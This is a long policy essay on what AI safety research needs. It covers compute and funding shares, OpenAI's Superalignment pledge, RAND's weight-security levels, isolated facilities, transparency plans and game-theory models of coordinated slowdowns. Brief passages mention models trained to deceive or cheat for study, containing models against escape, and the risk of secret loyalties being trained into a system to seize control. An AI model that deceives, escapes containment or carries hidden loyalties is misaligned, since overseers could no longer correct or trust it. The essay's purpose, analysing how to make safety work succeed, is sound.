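If findings from current models carry over well to more capable systems, developers should slow down now, because they can already learn most of what they need. If findings carry over badly, much of the research has to wait for more capable systems. That would support saving time for later, as Alexander recommends, or the long stop at human-expert level in *AI 2040*, and it would count against MIRI's halt.

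### What would settle the question

The research probably needs little time if safety methods from one generation of models keep working on the next few without major changes, but probably a long time if each generation brings serious new failures that earlier tests missed, or if those failures appear only after weeks of work. Developers could find out by recording, for every new model, which old methods still worked and how long it took to replace the others.

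Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing whether people can check automated research. One team would hide errors in a collection of papers, and another would look for them using AI. If reviewers found almost all the errors, even in work beyond their own expertise, developers could safely hand over more of the research. If reviewers kept missing important errors, people would have to check the work more slowly or develop better methods first.

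Developers could also publish a research plan that lists the problems they expect to solve before building superintelligence, how long each experiment takes, and which steps depend on others. Outsiders could then estimate the serial share instead of guessing it. A good first step would be for Anthropic to report what its alignment researchers learned during its delay of at least six weeks and what they still needed to know when training began.

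## How much money, staff and computing power does it need?

People who think safety research can keep up inside competing companies expect sales to pay for it. Supporters of pacing want rules that shift computing power from customers or capabilities research to safety research. A company that uses its lead to work on safety would have to multiply its safety work within weeks, so it would need staff and projects ready in advance. An international halt could cut the income that now pays for much of the safety research, and governments or donors would then have to replace that money.

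### What the research gets now

The best public figure on computing power covers one company for one week. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research and development computing power from July 13 to 20, 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). The estimate relies on best-effort labels, and a large training run that week would have lowered the share. Anthropic also points out that safety research usually needs less computing power than training a frontier model, so the percentage doesn't measure the company's whole safety effort (凤凰网, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026).

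Even a small share of Anthropic's computing power is worth a lot of money. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts the company's spending on computing power and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If half to three quarters of the third-quarter spending went to research and development, and the July week was typical, safety work used $300 million to $450 million worth of computing power that quarter.

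Grants to researchers outside the companies are much smaller. The Alignment Project, an international fund led by the UK AI Security Institute, awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round, an average of about £450,000 each. Britain's research agency ARIA has a £59 million program on AI safeguards. Open Philanthropy, the field's largest charitable funder, gave only about $12 million to technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. Now called Coefficient Giving, it was one of several funders that together promised over $30 million to one non-profit, FAR.AI, in 2025 (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026)).

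Nobody has measured the worldwide total. *Safety Spending at Scale*, a page in an online reference work, offers these guesses for 2025:

| Source of money | Guessed spending in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Frontier companies | $400 million to $700 million |
| Philanthropy | $150 million to $250 million |
| Governments | $100 million to $200 million |
| Universities | $50 million to $100 million |
| Total | $700 million to $1.25 billion |

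In the same year, Anthropic alone spent about $4.1 billion of its roughly $9.7 billion in total expenses on training models, according to Epoch AI's reading of press reports. The guessed worldwide total is 17% to 30% of that training bill. The guess may be too low or out of date, because Anthropic's safety computing power for a single quarter of 2026 could be worth about as much as the low guess for all the companies in 2025.

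Staff numbers are even less certain. People in the field often say a few thousand people work on AI risk, but that includes policy staff, and there are far fewer experienced alignment researchers. Researchers are also expensive. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at $400,000 a year, and an average Alignment Project grant would pay one person that salary for about a year and a half.

Publication counts are a poor substitute for spending figures. *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* used a language model to classify 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers by their titles. Such a count gives a short blog post the same weight as a year-long project and leaves out unpublished work.

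### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI far more capable than people. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led it. OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this problem over four years.

Both leaders resigned in May 2024, and Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved its work into other research groups (Goldman (2024)). Within days, Fortune (2024) published accounts from about half a dozen people familiar with the team. They said that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and that it never came close to getting 20%. By August, at least eight more researchers had left the company, including co-founder John Schulman (Fortune (2024)).

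OpenAI replied that it had promised the 20% to safety work across the whole company, not to one team, and that it was keeping the promise. Critics found this hard to believe because OpenAI had made the promise in its announcement of the team. According to Tech Brew, the *New Yorker* reported in 2026 that the team had received only 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

The wording also left room for very different amounts. One person told Fortune that OpenAI never made clear whether it meant 20% a year for four years or 5% a year, as Quartz noted. Either way, the promise covered a share of what OpenAI had in mid-2023, and the company has grown enormously since. You finds that its spending on computing power roughly triples each year. If its computing power had grown at that rate from 100 units, the pledge would have shrunk like this:

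| Year | OpenAI's computing power | Safety share at 20 units a year | Safety share at 5 units a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 300 | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| 3 | 900 | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 2,700 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

OpenAI could therefore have kept its promise exactly as worded and still given safety less than 1% of its computing power by the fourth year. The reported 1% to 2% is less than even the weaker reading of the promise required in the first year, if the *New Yorker*'s sources were counting the same computing power. A company would make a more useful pledge by promising a share of whatever computing power it has at the time and naming the teams that will get it.

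### Which resource is scarcest

Superalignment had well-known researchers and a rich employer, but its members said it ran short of chips. A safety team inside a company can lack computing power just because managers prefer to use it for something else.

Money has also been short outside the companies. The Alignment Project started with £15 million and awarded £27 million after more backers joined, which suggests that it found more good proposals than the original sum could fund. It also offers up to £5 million in cloud computing credits. When the fund opened, Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, called alignment "one of the most urgent and under-resourced challenges of our time", according to DIGIT.

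The shortage of money may not last. In *AI safety philanthropic capital*, PierreChuzeville (2026) asks how much of a coming wave of donations could reach AI safety, starting from an estimate that donors could spend $37 billion to $100 billion a year on all causes. If 1% of the lower figure went to AI safety, that would be $370 million a year, well above the guess for all philanthropic funding of AI safety in 2025. But some people in the field already argue that research can't absorb billions because there are too few researchers to fund.

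Training more researchers takes time. *Safety Spending at Scale* suggests that money and a deliberate effort to train people could transform the field within three to five years. That would be too slow if AI overtakes the best human researchers in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues expect.

Anthropic's $18,000 experiment with copies of Claude showed that AI systems can replace some of the missing labor. But people still have to choose the problems and check the results, and even experienced safety researchers often disagree about which proposals are worth pursuing. As AI takes over more routine work, people with good judgment about problems and results will probably be the scarcest resource.

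Researchers outside the companies also can't use a grant to buy access to a frontier developer's internal models. For a university group that wants to study the newest systems, an agreement with a developer could be more useful than a larger grant.

### Whether the money depends on the race

If the guesses for 2025 are roughly right, companies pay for more than half of all safety research. They also help fund research elsewhere. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's first £27 million, and the project's other backers include Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic. Tom Quinn asks in DIGIT whether even this support can keep pace with the industry's growth.

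Donors who hold AI shares can have a stake in the race too. According to Manifund, a platform for funding charitable projects, Coefficient Giving has arranged for some equity to benefit a malaria charity, so that Coefficient's AI policy grants stay independent of any financial interest in the companies affected.

A government could easily replace the money that companies spend on safety research. In 2025 that spending was, at a guess, less than 2% of what Anthropic now spends on computing power in a year. An international halt would also free chips and staff now used for capabilities work, although the companies might not want to keep paying for them. A supply of new frontier models to study would be harder to replace, because no amount of public money could provide one during a full halt.

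### Taking computing power from customers or from research

A company that wants to do more safety research can take computing power from its customers or from capabilities research. Gan's model of this choice covers the 18 months between AI that fully automates coding and AI that beats top experts at nearly everything. At the start, capabilities research gets 50% of the computing power, safety research 5% and customers 45%. In the model, the danger grows with capability, and safety knowledge reduces it.

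If safety research gets a share *s* of the computing power, it produces knowledge at

½ + ½ × √(*s* / 5%)

times the normal speed. Half of the learning needs no dedicated computing power, because a company learns something just by watching its models in use. The other half has diminishing returns. At the normal 5%, the accumulated knowledge halves the remaining danger about every eight months. Raising the share to 14.8% shortens that to about six months.

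The main version allows customers to lose 11.5% of the value of the services they would otherwise have received during the 18 months. Gan compares several ways of using that allowance without slowing capabilities research.

| Share of computing power for safety research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 5% throughout | 75% |
| 14.8% throughout | 58% |
| 26% at first, then 5% | 52% |
| More than a third at first, falling to 5% in steps | 51% |

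Starting early helps because knowledge gained at the beginning reduces the danger at every later stage. Customers also lose less, because the models they give up are weaker and the stock of chips is smaller. If the chance of catastrophe starts at 25% instead of 75%, the best of these schedules lowers it to 14%.

Taking computing power from capabilities research also delays each new capability, which gives safety researchers longer to prepare. In Gan's example, a percentage point taken from capabilities research reduces the danger 25% more than a point taken from customers, and delays the end of the period by about three days.

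But delay also hurts customers, because the company can use its capabilities research chips to serve them once the period ends. The more computing power customers could use then, the more they lose by waiting. If they would end up with more than 63.5% of the company's computing power, taking some from them now does less harm than slowing capabilities research. Below that share, slowing the research does less harm.

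This threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. If capabilities research starts with more than 64% of the computing power instead of 50%, it becomes the better source no matter how much customers could use later, because each point taken from a large share slows research less. Anthropic may already be in that position. According to its accounts, at least 73% of its spending on computing power in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. That figure includes free users and internal use, so the research share could be below 64%, but Gan concludes that on these accounts the company should slow capabilities research first.

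The size of the allowance matters too. Each further cut hurts customers more than the last, and above an allowance of about 30%, taking chips from capabilities research does less harm in every case. If the value people place on additional services falls off faster than Gan's main version assumes, the allowance should come from capabilities research even when customers could use every chip.

The large reduction in risk depends on assumptions nobody has tested. Gan sets the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, figures he takes from an example by the AI Futures Project. The model therefore can't be evidence that safety research works this well. The model also has no limit on the supply of researchers and assumes the danger ends after the 18 months. In a version where the danger continues, a fixed rule with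 the same allowance still leaves a 99% chance of catastrophe.

The model is more useful for comparing ways to divide computing power than for predicting risk. In most of the versions Gan tried, a regulator who didn't know how productive safety research was lost very little by committing to a fixed rule. Not knowing whether safety research also advances capabilities mattered much more, raising the chance of catastrophe by as much as 5.9 percentage points compared with an informed choice.

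### Research that serves both purposes

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the standard example of research that advances both safety and product development. Safety researchers helped develop it as a way to teach AI goals that are hard to write down. It also turned language models that only continued a text into assistants that follow instructions, which made them far easier to sell. A company could honestly have counted the work as safety research or as product development.

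If projects are sorted by their purpose, a company can easily call almost any project safety research. Sorting them by their effects requires predicting what a discovery will be good for, which scientists often get wrong. Early physicists who studied the motions of the stars, for example, found laws that also apply to objects on Earth.

Larsen and Dean's compute cap classifies research by its effects, so work that advances both safety and capabilities counts as capabilities research. Their main examples of capabilities research are experiments on algorithms and data, producing or filtering training data, training more capable models, and running existing models to help with any of this. They admit that they can't define the category precisely. They care less about the exact line than about preventing a company from making large capability gains through work that isn't counted as capabilities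 research. The company would also publish descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects from this uncounted work, so that outsiders could judge its classifications.

Data filtering shows why someone has to look at individual projects. Selecting the most instructive text makes a model more capable, but removing recipes for biological weapons doesn't, and the same program might do both. The definition is also better suited to limiting capabilities research than to measuring safety research. It would classify all the early work on human feedback as capabilities research, so a company that did a lot of that work would seem to be neglecting safety.

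### Proposals for a fixed share

Several proposals would reserve a fixed share of resources for safety, but the percentages apply to different resources. In 2024 Yoshua Bengio and other researchers called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. The AI Futures Project suggested devoting at least 25% of all of a company's computing power to safety.

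These two proposals are closer than they look. If research and development takes three quarters of a company's computing power, a third of that is 25% of the total. Under the same assumption, Anthropic's 6% is 4.5% of the total, so the company would have to raise its safety share more than fivefold to meet either target.

Neither percentage is based on a list of research projects and the resources each would need. The AI Futures Project presents its 25% as an example. It wants companies to do more safety research but still have enough computing power to earn money. Some of that research, including work on better monitoring, needs many chips. The recommended starting level is 5%, so little would be lost even if companies used all of it to advance capabilities. Regulators would then adjust the rules until the work produced safety results without advancing capabilities too much, before raising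 the minimum.

Published safety research would still advance capabilities somewhat. To estimate its plan's effects, the project assumes that the 25% for safety advances capabilities as much as putting another 5% into them directly. The plan leaves only 5% for capabilities research, so this would double the effective share for capabilities.

A quarter of Anthropic's computing power would currently cost about $10 billion a year, at least eight times a rough guess of what the whole world spent on safety research in 2025. That money would pay for more than half a million experiments like the $18,000 one with copies of Claude, and nobody could check that many results. This is a good reason to start with a low share and raise it as researchers find ways to use more. The AI Futures Project also proposes letting companies meet the minimum by donating computing power to safety non-profits, which could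 help groups that have good ideas but few chips.

### What would settle the question

Anthropic published figures for one week. Every frontier developer would have to publish the same figures over a longer period, using common definitions. The reports should include staff numbers and how often safety teams dropped or postponed a project for lack of chips. Anthropic expects its figures to change if companies agree to slow down, so reports that began before such an agreement would show where the computing power went.

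Grant-makers could report how many proposals they considered good enough to fund but turned down for lack of money. If they turned down many, money is still scarce. If funds go unspent because too few proposals are good enough, the field needs experienced people more than money.

A company could also test directly whether more computing power helps by doubling the allowance of half its safety teams, chosen at random. After six months, outside researchers could compare the results without knowing which teams had received more. If the two groups did about equally well, a 25% minimum would mostly pay for chips that safety researchers can't yet use well.

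## Would isolation and secured facilities help the research?

The plan to spend a lead on safety research depends most on secrecy, because it fails if a rival steals the leader's model. Supporters of pacing also want better security, but they want outside evaluators to see what companies are doing. People who think safety research can keep up inside competing companies rely on those companies selling models and learning from their use, which limits how tightly the companies can restrict access to them. Among supporters of an international halt, MIRI would ban much of the research, while the AI Futures Project would publish almost all of it.

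### What isolation could protect

Isolation can prevent theft, shield researchers from commercial pressure, or contain a dangerous model. A secured facility is a research site protected against theft, leaks and escape, but it doesn't necessarily remove commercial pressure, so a company could guard its models perfectly and still rush them to market.

Preventing theft of a developer's work gives safety researchers time, because the developer keeps its lead only as long as rivals have to do the work themselves. Isolation from commercial pressure would let researchers finish their tests without having to meet a release date. A state laboratory has no customers, but its government may be just as impatient to beat another country.

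Containment matters because safety researchers deliberately create dangerous models. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on companies' internal models, lists several kinds: models without safeguards, models trained to deceive or cheat so that researchers can study the behavior, and models tuned to show how much harm they could do. Good containment would make these experiments safer, as special laboratories do for work with dangerous germs. But researchers can't learn everything about a model in isolation. OpenAI discovered some of the faults in its long-running model only when staff used it for ordinary work.

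### How theft and distillation use up a lead

In the earlier example, a leader six months ahead of its rivals had about nine weeks for safety research. If a rival steals methods that save it a third of the remaining work, the leader has fewer than four weeks left. If the rival steals the finished model, the leader has no time left.

A thief who takes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can run it without filters or monitoring. If several careful companies stop together, as Alexander proposes, a thief only has to break into the least secure one.

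Methods are valuable even without the weights. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) warn that stealing methods could save a rival years of progress. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that stealing one year's worth of better methods could let a rival do as much with its chips as it could with three times as many. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, warned in *Lock Down the Labs* (2024) that companies were already developing the key methods for far more powerful AI. Better security later would not recover methods that rivals had already stolen.

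Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. A rival can collect those outputs as an ordinary customer, so securing the weights doesn't prevent distillation. A leader that stops releasing new models gives rivals nothing new to distill, which helps if it wants to use its lead for safety research, but it loses sales. *AI 2040* keeps frontier models available to the public, and Larsen says one of the plan's unsolved problems is how to better limit what others can gain from distillation.

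### RAND's five security levels

The research organization RAND (2024) defined five levels of security for model weights, based on interviews with 32 experts. Each level describes the attackers a system should usually be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers | Examples of protection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Strong passwords and encrypted disks |
| 2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted attacks | Weights stay on servers, never on laptops |
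| 3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Monitoring for insider threats, and interfaces that make copying weights difficult |
| 4 | Leading state agencies in their routine operations | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave, and four independent layers of security |
| 5 | The most capable states in their highest-priority operations | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, and eight independent layers |

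The experts largely agreed about the lowest two levels and disagreed most about the highest two. Some thought the measures for level 3 would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND judged in 2024 that level 5 was "currently not possible" and that developing the missing protections might take about five years.

### What the highest level would cost

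*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out draft requirements for level 5, developed with help from security staff at frontier companies. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

Their design has a research network with no connection to the outside world. The weights of the most dangerous models stay in smaller "enclaves" within it. Anyone who trains, runs or studies the internal workings of such a model must do so inside an enclave, which runs only code that staff have tested and signed. Each enclave occupies a single site, and large transfers between enclaves travel on encrypted disks. New data from outside is held for automatic screening and human review.

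These rules could slow safety research badly. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, each AI agent could try about 30 methods in at most two days. If every attempt needed new code that took a day to approve, 30 consecutive attempts would take a month. Thiergart and colleagues reduce this problem by letting AI systems run research experiments in confined areas outside the enclaves. But interpretability researchers need the weights themselves, so they would face the strictest rules.

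Tighter security could also limit researchers' access to models. Some of RAND's experts thought a company could not protect its weights unless it restricted access to a few dozen people or fewer. Others thought this unnecessary or impractical. RAND suggests interfaces that let many researchers use a model without letting anyone copy it. These would be enough for many safety tests, but perhaps not for examining the model in ways the interface's designers didn't expect.

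Protecting ideas would disrupt people's lives even more. A valuable training method can fit into a short conversation, so guarding weights isn't enough. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' highest level of protection includes a ban on remote work, travel restrictions and housing on site. Nobody could work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. They admit that this separation is especially hard in AI research, where people often need to combine findings from different areas. Some safety researchers would presumably refuse to live this way, and the field already has too few experienced people.

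### Where the companies stand

*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier companies at roughly level 3, which would not stop a capable state. In April 2026, unauthorized users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model released only to selected organizations, through a contractor's access. In March, Anthropic had accidentally exposed information about that model and the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code. These incidents suggest that ordinary mistakes are still a problem, though none involved stolen weights.

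Anthropic's own documents also show limits to its security. In May 2025, the company removed sophisticated insiders from the threats that its security standard for more dangerous models had to cover. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, its 2026 revision, says the company may be unable to reach the highest levels of security alone. Anthropic has started on some level 4 measures, such as allowing only approved programs to run. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, an earlier comparison of companies' plans, found that Google DeepMind's plans went no further than level 4.

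Thiergart and colleagues hope to make it possible by 2028 or 2029 for a company to reach level 5 within six months of deciding to. Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. If both timelines hold, companies will have such a system at least several months before they can protect it from the most determined states.

Competition is part of the reason. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo describes the same collective action problem in security spending and points out that companies bear only a fraction of the harm from an attack. A law could require all of them to spend more. Governments may also have to help directly, since private employers can't vet staff as thoroughly as an intelligence agency can.

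### Designs for a shared or national facility

The investor Ian Hogarth proposed a more complete kind of isolation in *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, a 2023 *Financial Times* essay. His "island" would be a highly secure facility and the only place where anyone could try to build AI far more capable than people. Later that year, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed the Multinational AGI Consortium, which would have sole rights to develop advanced AI.

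Others call for a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory. The name covers several ideas. Larsen uses it for an international project to build frontier AI while regulation keeps all other projects well behind. The fourth design is a single national project. In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to build AGI, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) recount in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*.

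| Design | Who governs it | Work inside | Work outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hogarth's island | An intergovernmental body | The most powerful AI, which can leave only when proven safe | Attempts to build such AI are illegal |
| Multinational consortium | Member states | All advanced general-purpose AI, with a focus on safety | Specialized AI continues |
| CERN for AI, in Larsen's sense | Participating countries | Frontier AI | Less capable AI continues |
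| Single national project | One government, probably with companies | AGI, usually with the aim of getting it first | Other countries carry on |

Nobody has started a version of the project with sole rights to build advanced AI. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI still compete to train frontier models. The European Commission compared its 2025 plan for large, publicly supported computing centers to a CERN for AI, but those centers would give scientists and companies more computing power, not restrict who can build advanced systems. In November 2025 the US government compared its new Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project, but that program applies AI to scientific research and doesn't restrict the companies' own projects.

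Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) examines whether governments should develop AGI together. The research organization also wrote a draft treaty in plain English, but doesn't plan to continue most of this work.

The island and the consortium would do most to remove commercial pressure, because no competitor could legally overtake them. But both depend on the same international enforcement as a halt. If one major country refused to join, the facility would be in a race with that country. A national project would be in a race with other countries from the start. The commission wanted the United States to race for AGI, so its program might give safety researchers better security without giving them more time.

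Unlike CERN, whose founding convention requires it to publish its results, a laboratory for dangerous AI would have to keep many of its results secret. Its member countries would have to decide which of their own scientists could see the work and whether they could ever take home what they learned.

### One project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares a single project with several regulated ones and favors several, though with little confidence.

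A single project would end racing between Western companies, although teams inside it might still compete. It could ease or worsen the race with China. Combining all the chips could lengthen the American lead and leave more time for safety later. But China might combine its own projects in response, and bureaucracy might slow the American one. Leaders who had created the American project to beat China might also find it politically harder to stop at the critical moment.

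A single project could also make security better or worse. It would have fewer systems to protect and more help from the government, but it would be a more tempting target, and a very large project would have many employees and buildings. Forethought thinks that the project's weights would be harder to steal, but that other countries would make more effort to steal them. A government could instead provide strong security to several companies, or require them to have it.

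Forethought's main objection is that a single project would concentrate power. Competing companies have the expertise and the motive to expose one another's misconduct. Without them, a few people could more easily train secret loyalties into a powerful system and use it to seize control. The project's founders could add checks, such as letting outside companies sell access to its models, but a government could later remove those checks. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) also treats the chain of command as a separate security question.

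But having several projects also creates more chances for a disaster. If three projects each have an independent 10% chance of building a catastrophic system, the chance that at least one does is about 27%. The real figure could be lower, because companies with similar methods tend to share weaknesses, or higher, because competition makes each company less careful. How the number of projects affects safety depends on whether regulation can make several companies nearly as careful as a single project could be.

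### What secrecy costs safety research

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, describes her experience with secrecy in *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026), on the blog Planned Obsolescence. METR had spent months studying the risk of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta losing control of their models.

Every question the evaluators sent the companies needed an obvious connection to that risk. They could ask whether a model reasoned in a form people can't read, but not for a general description of how the company trained it, so they had little chance of discovering a danger they hadn't thought of. A friend of Cotra's compared this to checking a building's security without its blueprints, by asking whether anyone knew of an unlocked door.

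Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the companies' answers, and the companies could decide what to remove from the published report. For months, only a small group at METR could discuss all the evidence. When the group could talk to more people, those people raised many new considerations. In one exercise, a METR employee worked inside a company for three weeks and couldn't even tell his manager how it was going.

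This evidence comes from one organization, but it shows how secrecy can slow research as well as public oversight. If safety researchers share a mistaken assumption, as Bowkis and colleagues fear, they need critics who don't share it. A laboratory that admits only a few vetted people will have fewer such critics.

Cotra doesn't expect full transparency soon. It would destroy much of what makes the companies valuable and require the United States to give up a large part of its lead over China. She expects a more limited system based on outside auditors, and considers embedded evaluators a promising part of it.

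### AI 2040's plan for public research

*AI 2040* would make almost all AI research public while keeping model weights secret. The plan would separate data centers that serve customers from those where companies develop new models. The public could see the code, experiments and models' written reasoning in the development centers. No one, including the companies' own researchers, could directly view the weights.

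Anyone could buy computing power at the secured facilities and run experiments on the latest models, just as the companies' researchers do. A university group could study a model during training without having to take a copy off-site. The companies would still own and operate the equipment, and American and Chinese monitors would check that they recorded their work honestly.

The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* protects model weights mainly by limiting all outgoing data to about one megabyte per second. Copying a one-terabyte model at that speed would take more than 11 days, even if the thief had the whole connection, but sending a page describing a new training method would take a small fraction of a second. The limit can therefore protect the weights while still letting researchers share ideas.

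Its authors compare this with two more secretive systems and give rough guesses of how much algorithmic progress would leak from each.

| System | Who can see the research | Progress that leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Total transparency | Almost everyone | 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and auditors on site, who can come and go, and readers of redacted reports | 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors who live on site and can't communicate with the outside | 14% |

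Total transparency would not leak everything, partly because the training data and some of the training settings would stay secret. Even the middle option would leak almost half, because people remember what they have seen. The authors say they are not security experts and would like security experts to make their own estimates.

They choose total transparency because they worry more about bad regulation than about secret projects. Under the more secretive systems, officials would depend on a few experts, many of them employees of the companies they regulate. Public research would let anyone challenge a company's safety case. It would also give many more alignment researchers access to frontier models.

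Publication could also weaken the race. Companies now have a reason to develop models that reason in a form people can't read, because it might give them an advantage. If rivals could see and copy the method immediately, much of that advantage would disappear. A company might still want a more capable product, but it would have less reason to give up readable reasoning, which is useful for monitoring its models.

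The paper also describes disadvantages. Companies might avoid research that could make their models look bad if they had to publish the results. Leading companies and much of the US government would probably oppose the plan. Publishing also can't be undone, while a government that starts with secrecy can open the research later. That is a good reason to begin with methods whose theft would do little harm.

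The plan also depends heavily on the international agreement. Published methods could help a secret project build dangerous AI, and *AI 2040* addresses this mainly by limiting how many new methods anyone develops. Without that limit, publishing everything would erase much of the lead that a careful company hoped to use for safety work. Total transparency therefore suits *AI 2040* much better than it suits Alexander's Plan C.

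### Which research belongs inside

Research that needs access to dangerous model weights benefits most from isolation. Examples include interpretability work on the newest models, tests of how much harm a model could do without safeguards, and experiments on models trained to deceive. Strict rules would slow this work, but a company might not be able to do it responsibly without containment.

Isolation does the most harm to research that depends on outside criticism or ordinary use. Outsiders need to see a safety case to find its mistakes, and developers need real users to discover some faults. Theory and experiments on small models usually gain little from secrecy, since a thief would get nothing dangerous. Work that also reveals how to make models more capable is an exception.

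A sensible arrangement would therefore secure weights and dangerous models but publish safety methods, test results and evidence of failures wherever possible. Isolating whole research teams makes sense mainly for a leading developer that has stopped releasing models and has only months to use its lead. Even then, outside researchers should work inside the facility, because the developer's own staff could all miss the same mistake.

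### What would settle the question

A company could have two similar teams do the same safety project, one under the draft rules for level 5 and the other under its normal rules. After three months, it could compare how many experiments each had finished and what they had found. If the secured team did nearly as much, the main argument against strict security would be much weaker. Meanwhile, government hackers could try to steal a harmless model from each team to test how much protection the rules provide.

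Another experiment could measure how much secrecy hinders outside review. A developer would plant known flaws in a model and its safety case, then give one group of outside researchers the full records and another only the redacted answers that evaluators usually get. If both groups found the same flaws, auditors could probably find flaws without public access to the records. If the group with full records found many more, companies would need to give outsiders much wider access, even if some of the companies' methods leaked.

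## Can a shared slowdown hold?

Three of the four views need rivals to slow down or stop together. An international halt needs almost every country to comply for years. Pacing needs the frontier companies to comply now and China to join eventually. Even the plan to spend a lead works much better if several careful companies stop at the same time. The fourth view, that safety research can keep up inside competing companies, doesn't depend on an agreement, so evidence that agreements fail would support it.

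A shared slowdown is stable if each party prefers complying to cheating while the others comply, and if each can detect cheating in time to respond. The first condition depends mostly on how dangerous the parties think racing is, and the second on verification.

### When two companies would rather slow down

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change how fast they develop AI at any moment, from stopping completely to racing. Safety research determines how capable AI can be without risk, and it advances at a fixed pace, slower than AI capability grows in a race. If either company's AI exceeds the safe level, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both companies' profits. Until then, each company's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's.

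Suppose racing makes a company's own profits grow by 40% a year and shrinks its rival's by 20% a year, and safety research moves at half the speed of a race. If both companies race, their profits grow by 20% a year. If both keep to the pace of safety research, their profits grow by 10% a year and they face no risk of disaster. Racing therefore adds 10 percentage points of growth, so both companies do better by racing if the risk of disaster is below 10% a year.

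If the risk is above 10% a year, both companies would be better off going slowly, but that isn't enough to end a race. A company that is slightly ahead can slow to the safe pace, which cuts its growth from 40% to 20%. If its rival never slows down, this provides only a short period of safety, because the rival soon catches up and passes the safe level itself. Slowing down against such a rival is worthwhile only if the risk is above 20% a year. Between 10% and 20%, either a race or a slowdown can last, depending on what each company expects the other to do.

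If *a* is the growth from a company's own progress, *b* the loss from its rival's, and *g* the speed of safety research as a share of full speed, the two limits are

(1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*) and (1 − *g*)*a*.

The table shows what each path is worth to a company in the example, measured in years of current profit, if the company discounts future profits by 30% a year.

| Yearly risk above the safe level | Both race | Both keep to the safe pace | What can last |
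|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.7 | 5 | A race |
| 15% | 4 | 5 | Either |
| 25% | 2.9 | 5 | A slowdown |

In the middle row, each company needs assurance that the other will keep to the safe pace. Fudenberg and Koh show that a simple threat can provide it. Both companies keep to the safe pace, but if either breaks it, both race forever. The threat is believable because racing is the best response to a rival that races. Without such an understanding, a company does worse by slowing down alone. In one of their examples, a leader that slows down until a determined racer catches up ends about 1.5% worse off than if it had kept racing.

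The companies also have to agree about the danger. If one thinks the risk is 15% a year and the other thinks it is 5%, the second will race whatever the first does. Faster safety research helps because companies give up less speed by keeping to the safe pace. If the safe pace were three quarters of full speed instead of half, the limits in the example would fall from 10% and 20% to 5% and 10%.

Parts of the model are less encouraging for supporters of pacing. In the slowdown that Fudenberg and Koh describe, the company that is behind keeps racing until it catches up, and then both keep to the safe pace. This means the leader has to give up its lead, and American officials don't want to give up the US lead over China.

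The other problem arises if capabilities are already above the safe level. Two evenly matched companies then have to stop advancing capabilities completely and live with the risk until safety research catches up. In the example, they would wait at most about one year if the risk were 15% a year, and about two years if it were 25%. If the research took longer, both would do better by racing. Companies that consider only their profits might therefore sustain a short slowdown on their own, but not the many years that Lifland thinks are necessary.

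Real companies might do better than this. In the model, companies lose only profits in a disaster, and Fudenberg and Koh note that companies that also cared about the public's losses would find it easier to slow down. But real slowdowns would involve more than two parties, and nobody can measure the safe level or the risk as precisely as the model assumes.

### Why hidden progress makes restraint harder

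In another version of the model, rivals see a company's progress only after a fixed delay, because the company uses new AI systems internally before releasing them. A company that cheats can build a lead during the delay, and it keeps that lead even if its rival then starts racing too.

With the numbers above, the longest delay that a slowdown can survive depends on the risk:

| Yearly risk | Longest delay a slowdown can survive |
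|---|---|
| Below 10% | None |
| 11% | 6 months |
| 12% | 13 months |
| 15% | 3 years |
| 20% or more | Any |

Secrecy does the most damage to a shared slowdown when the companies only slightly prefer slowing down, because even a small advantage from cheating is then enough to tempt them.

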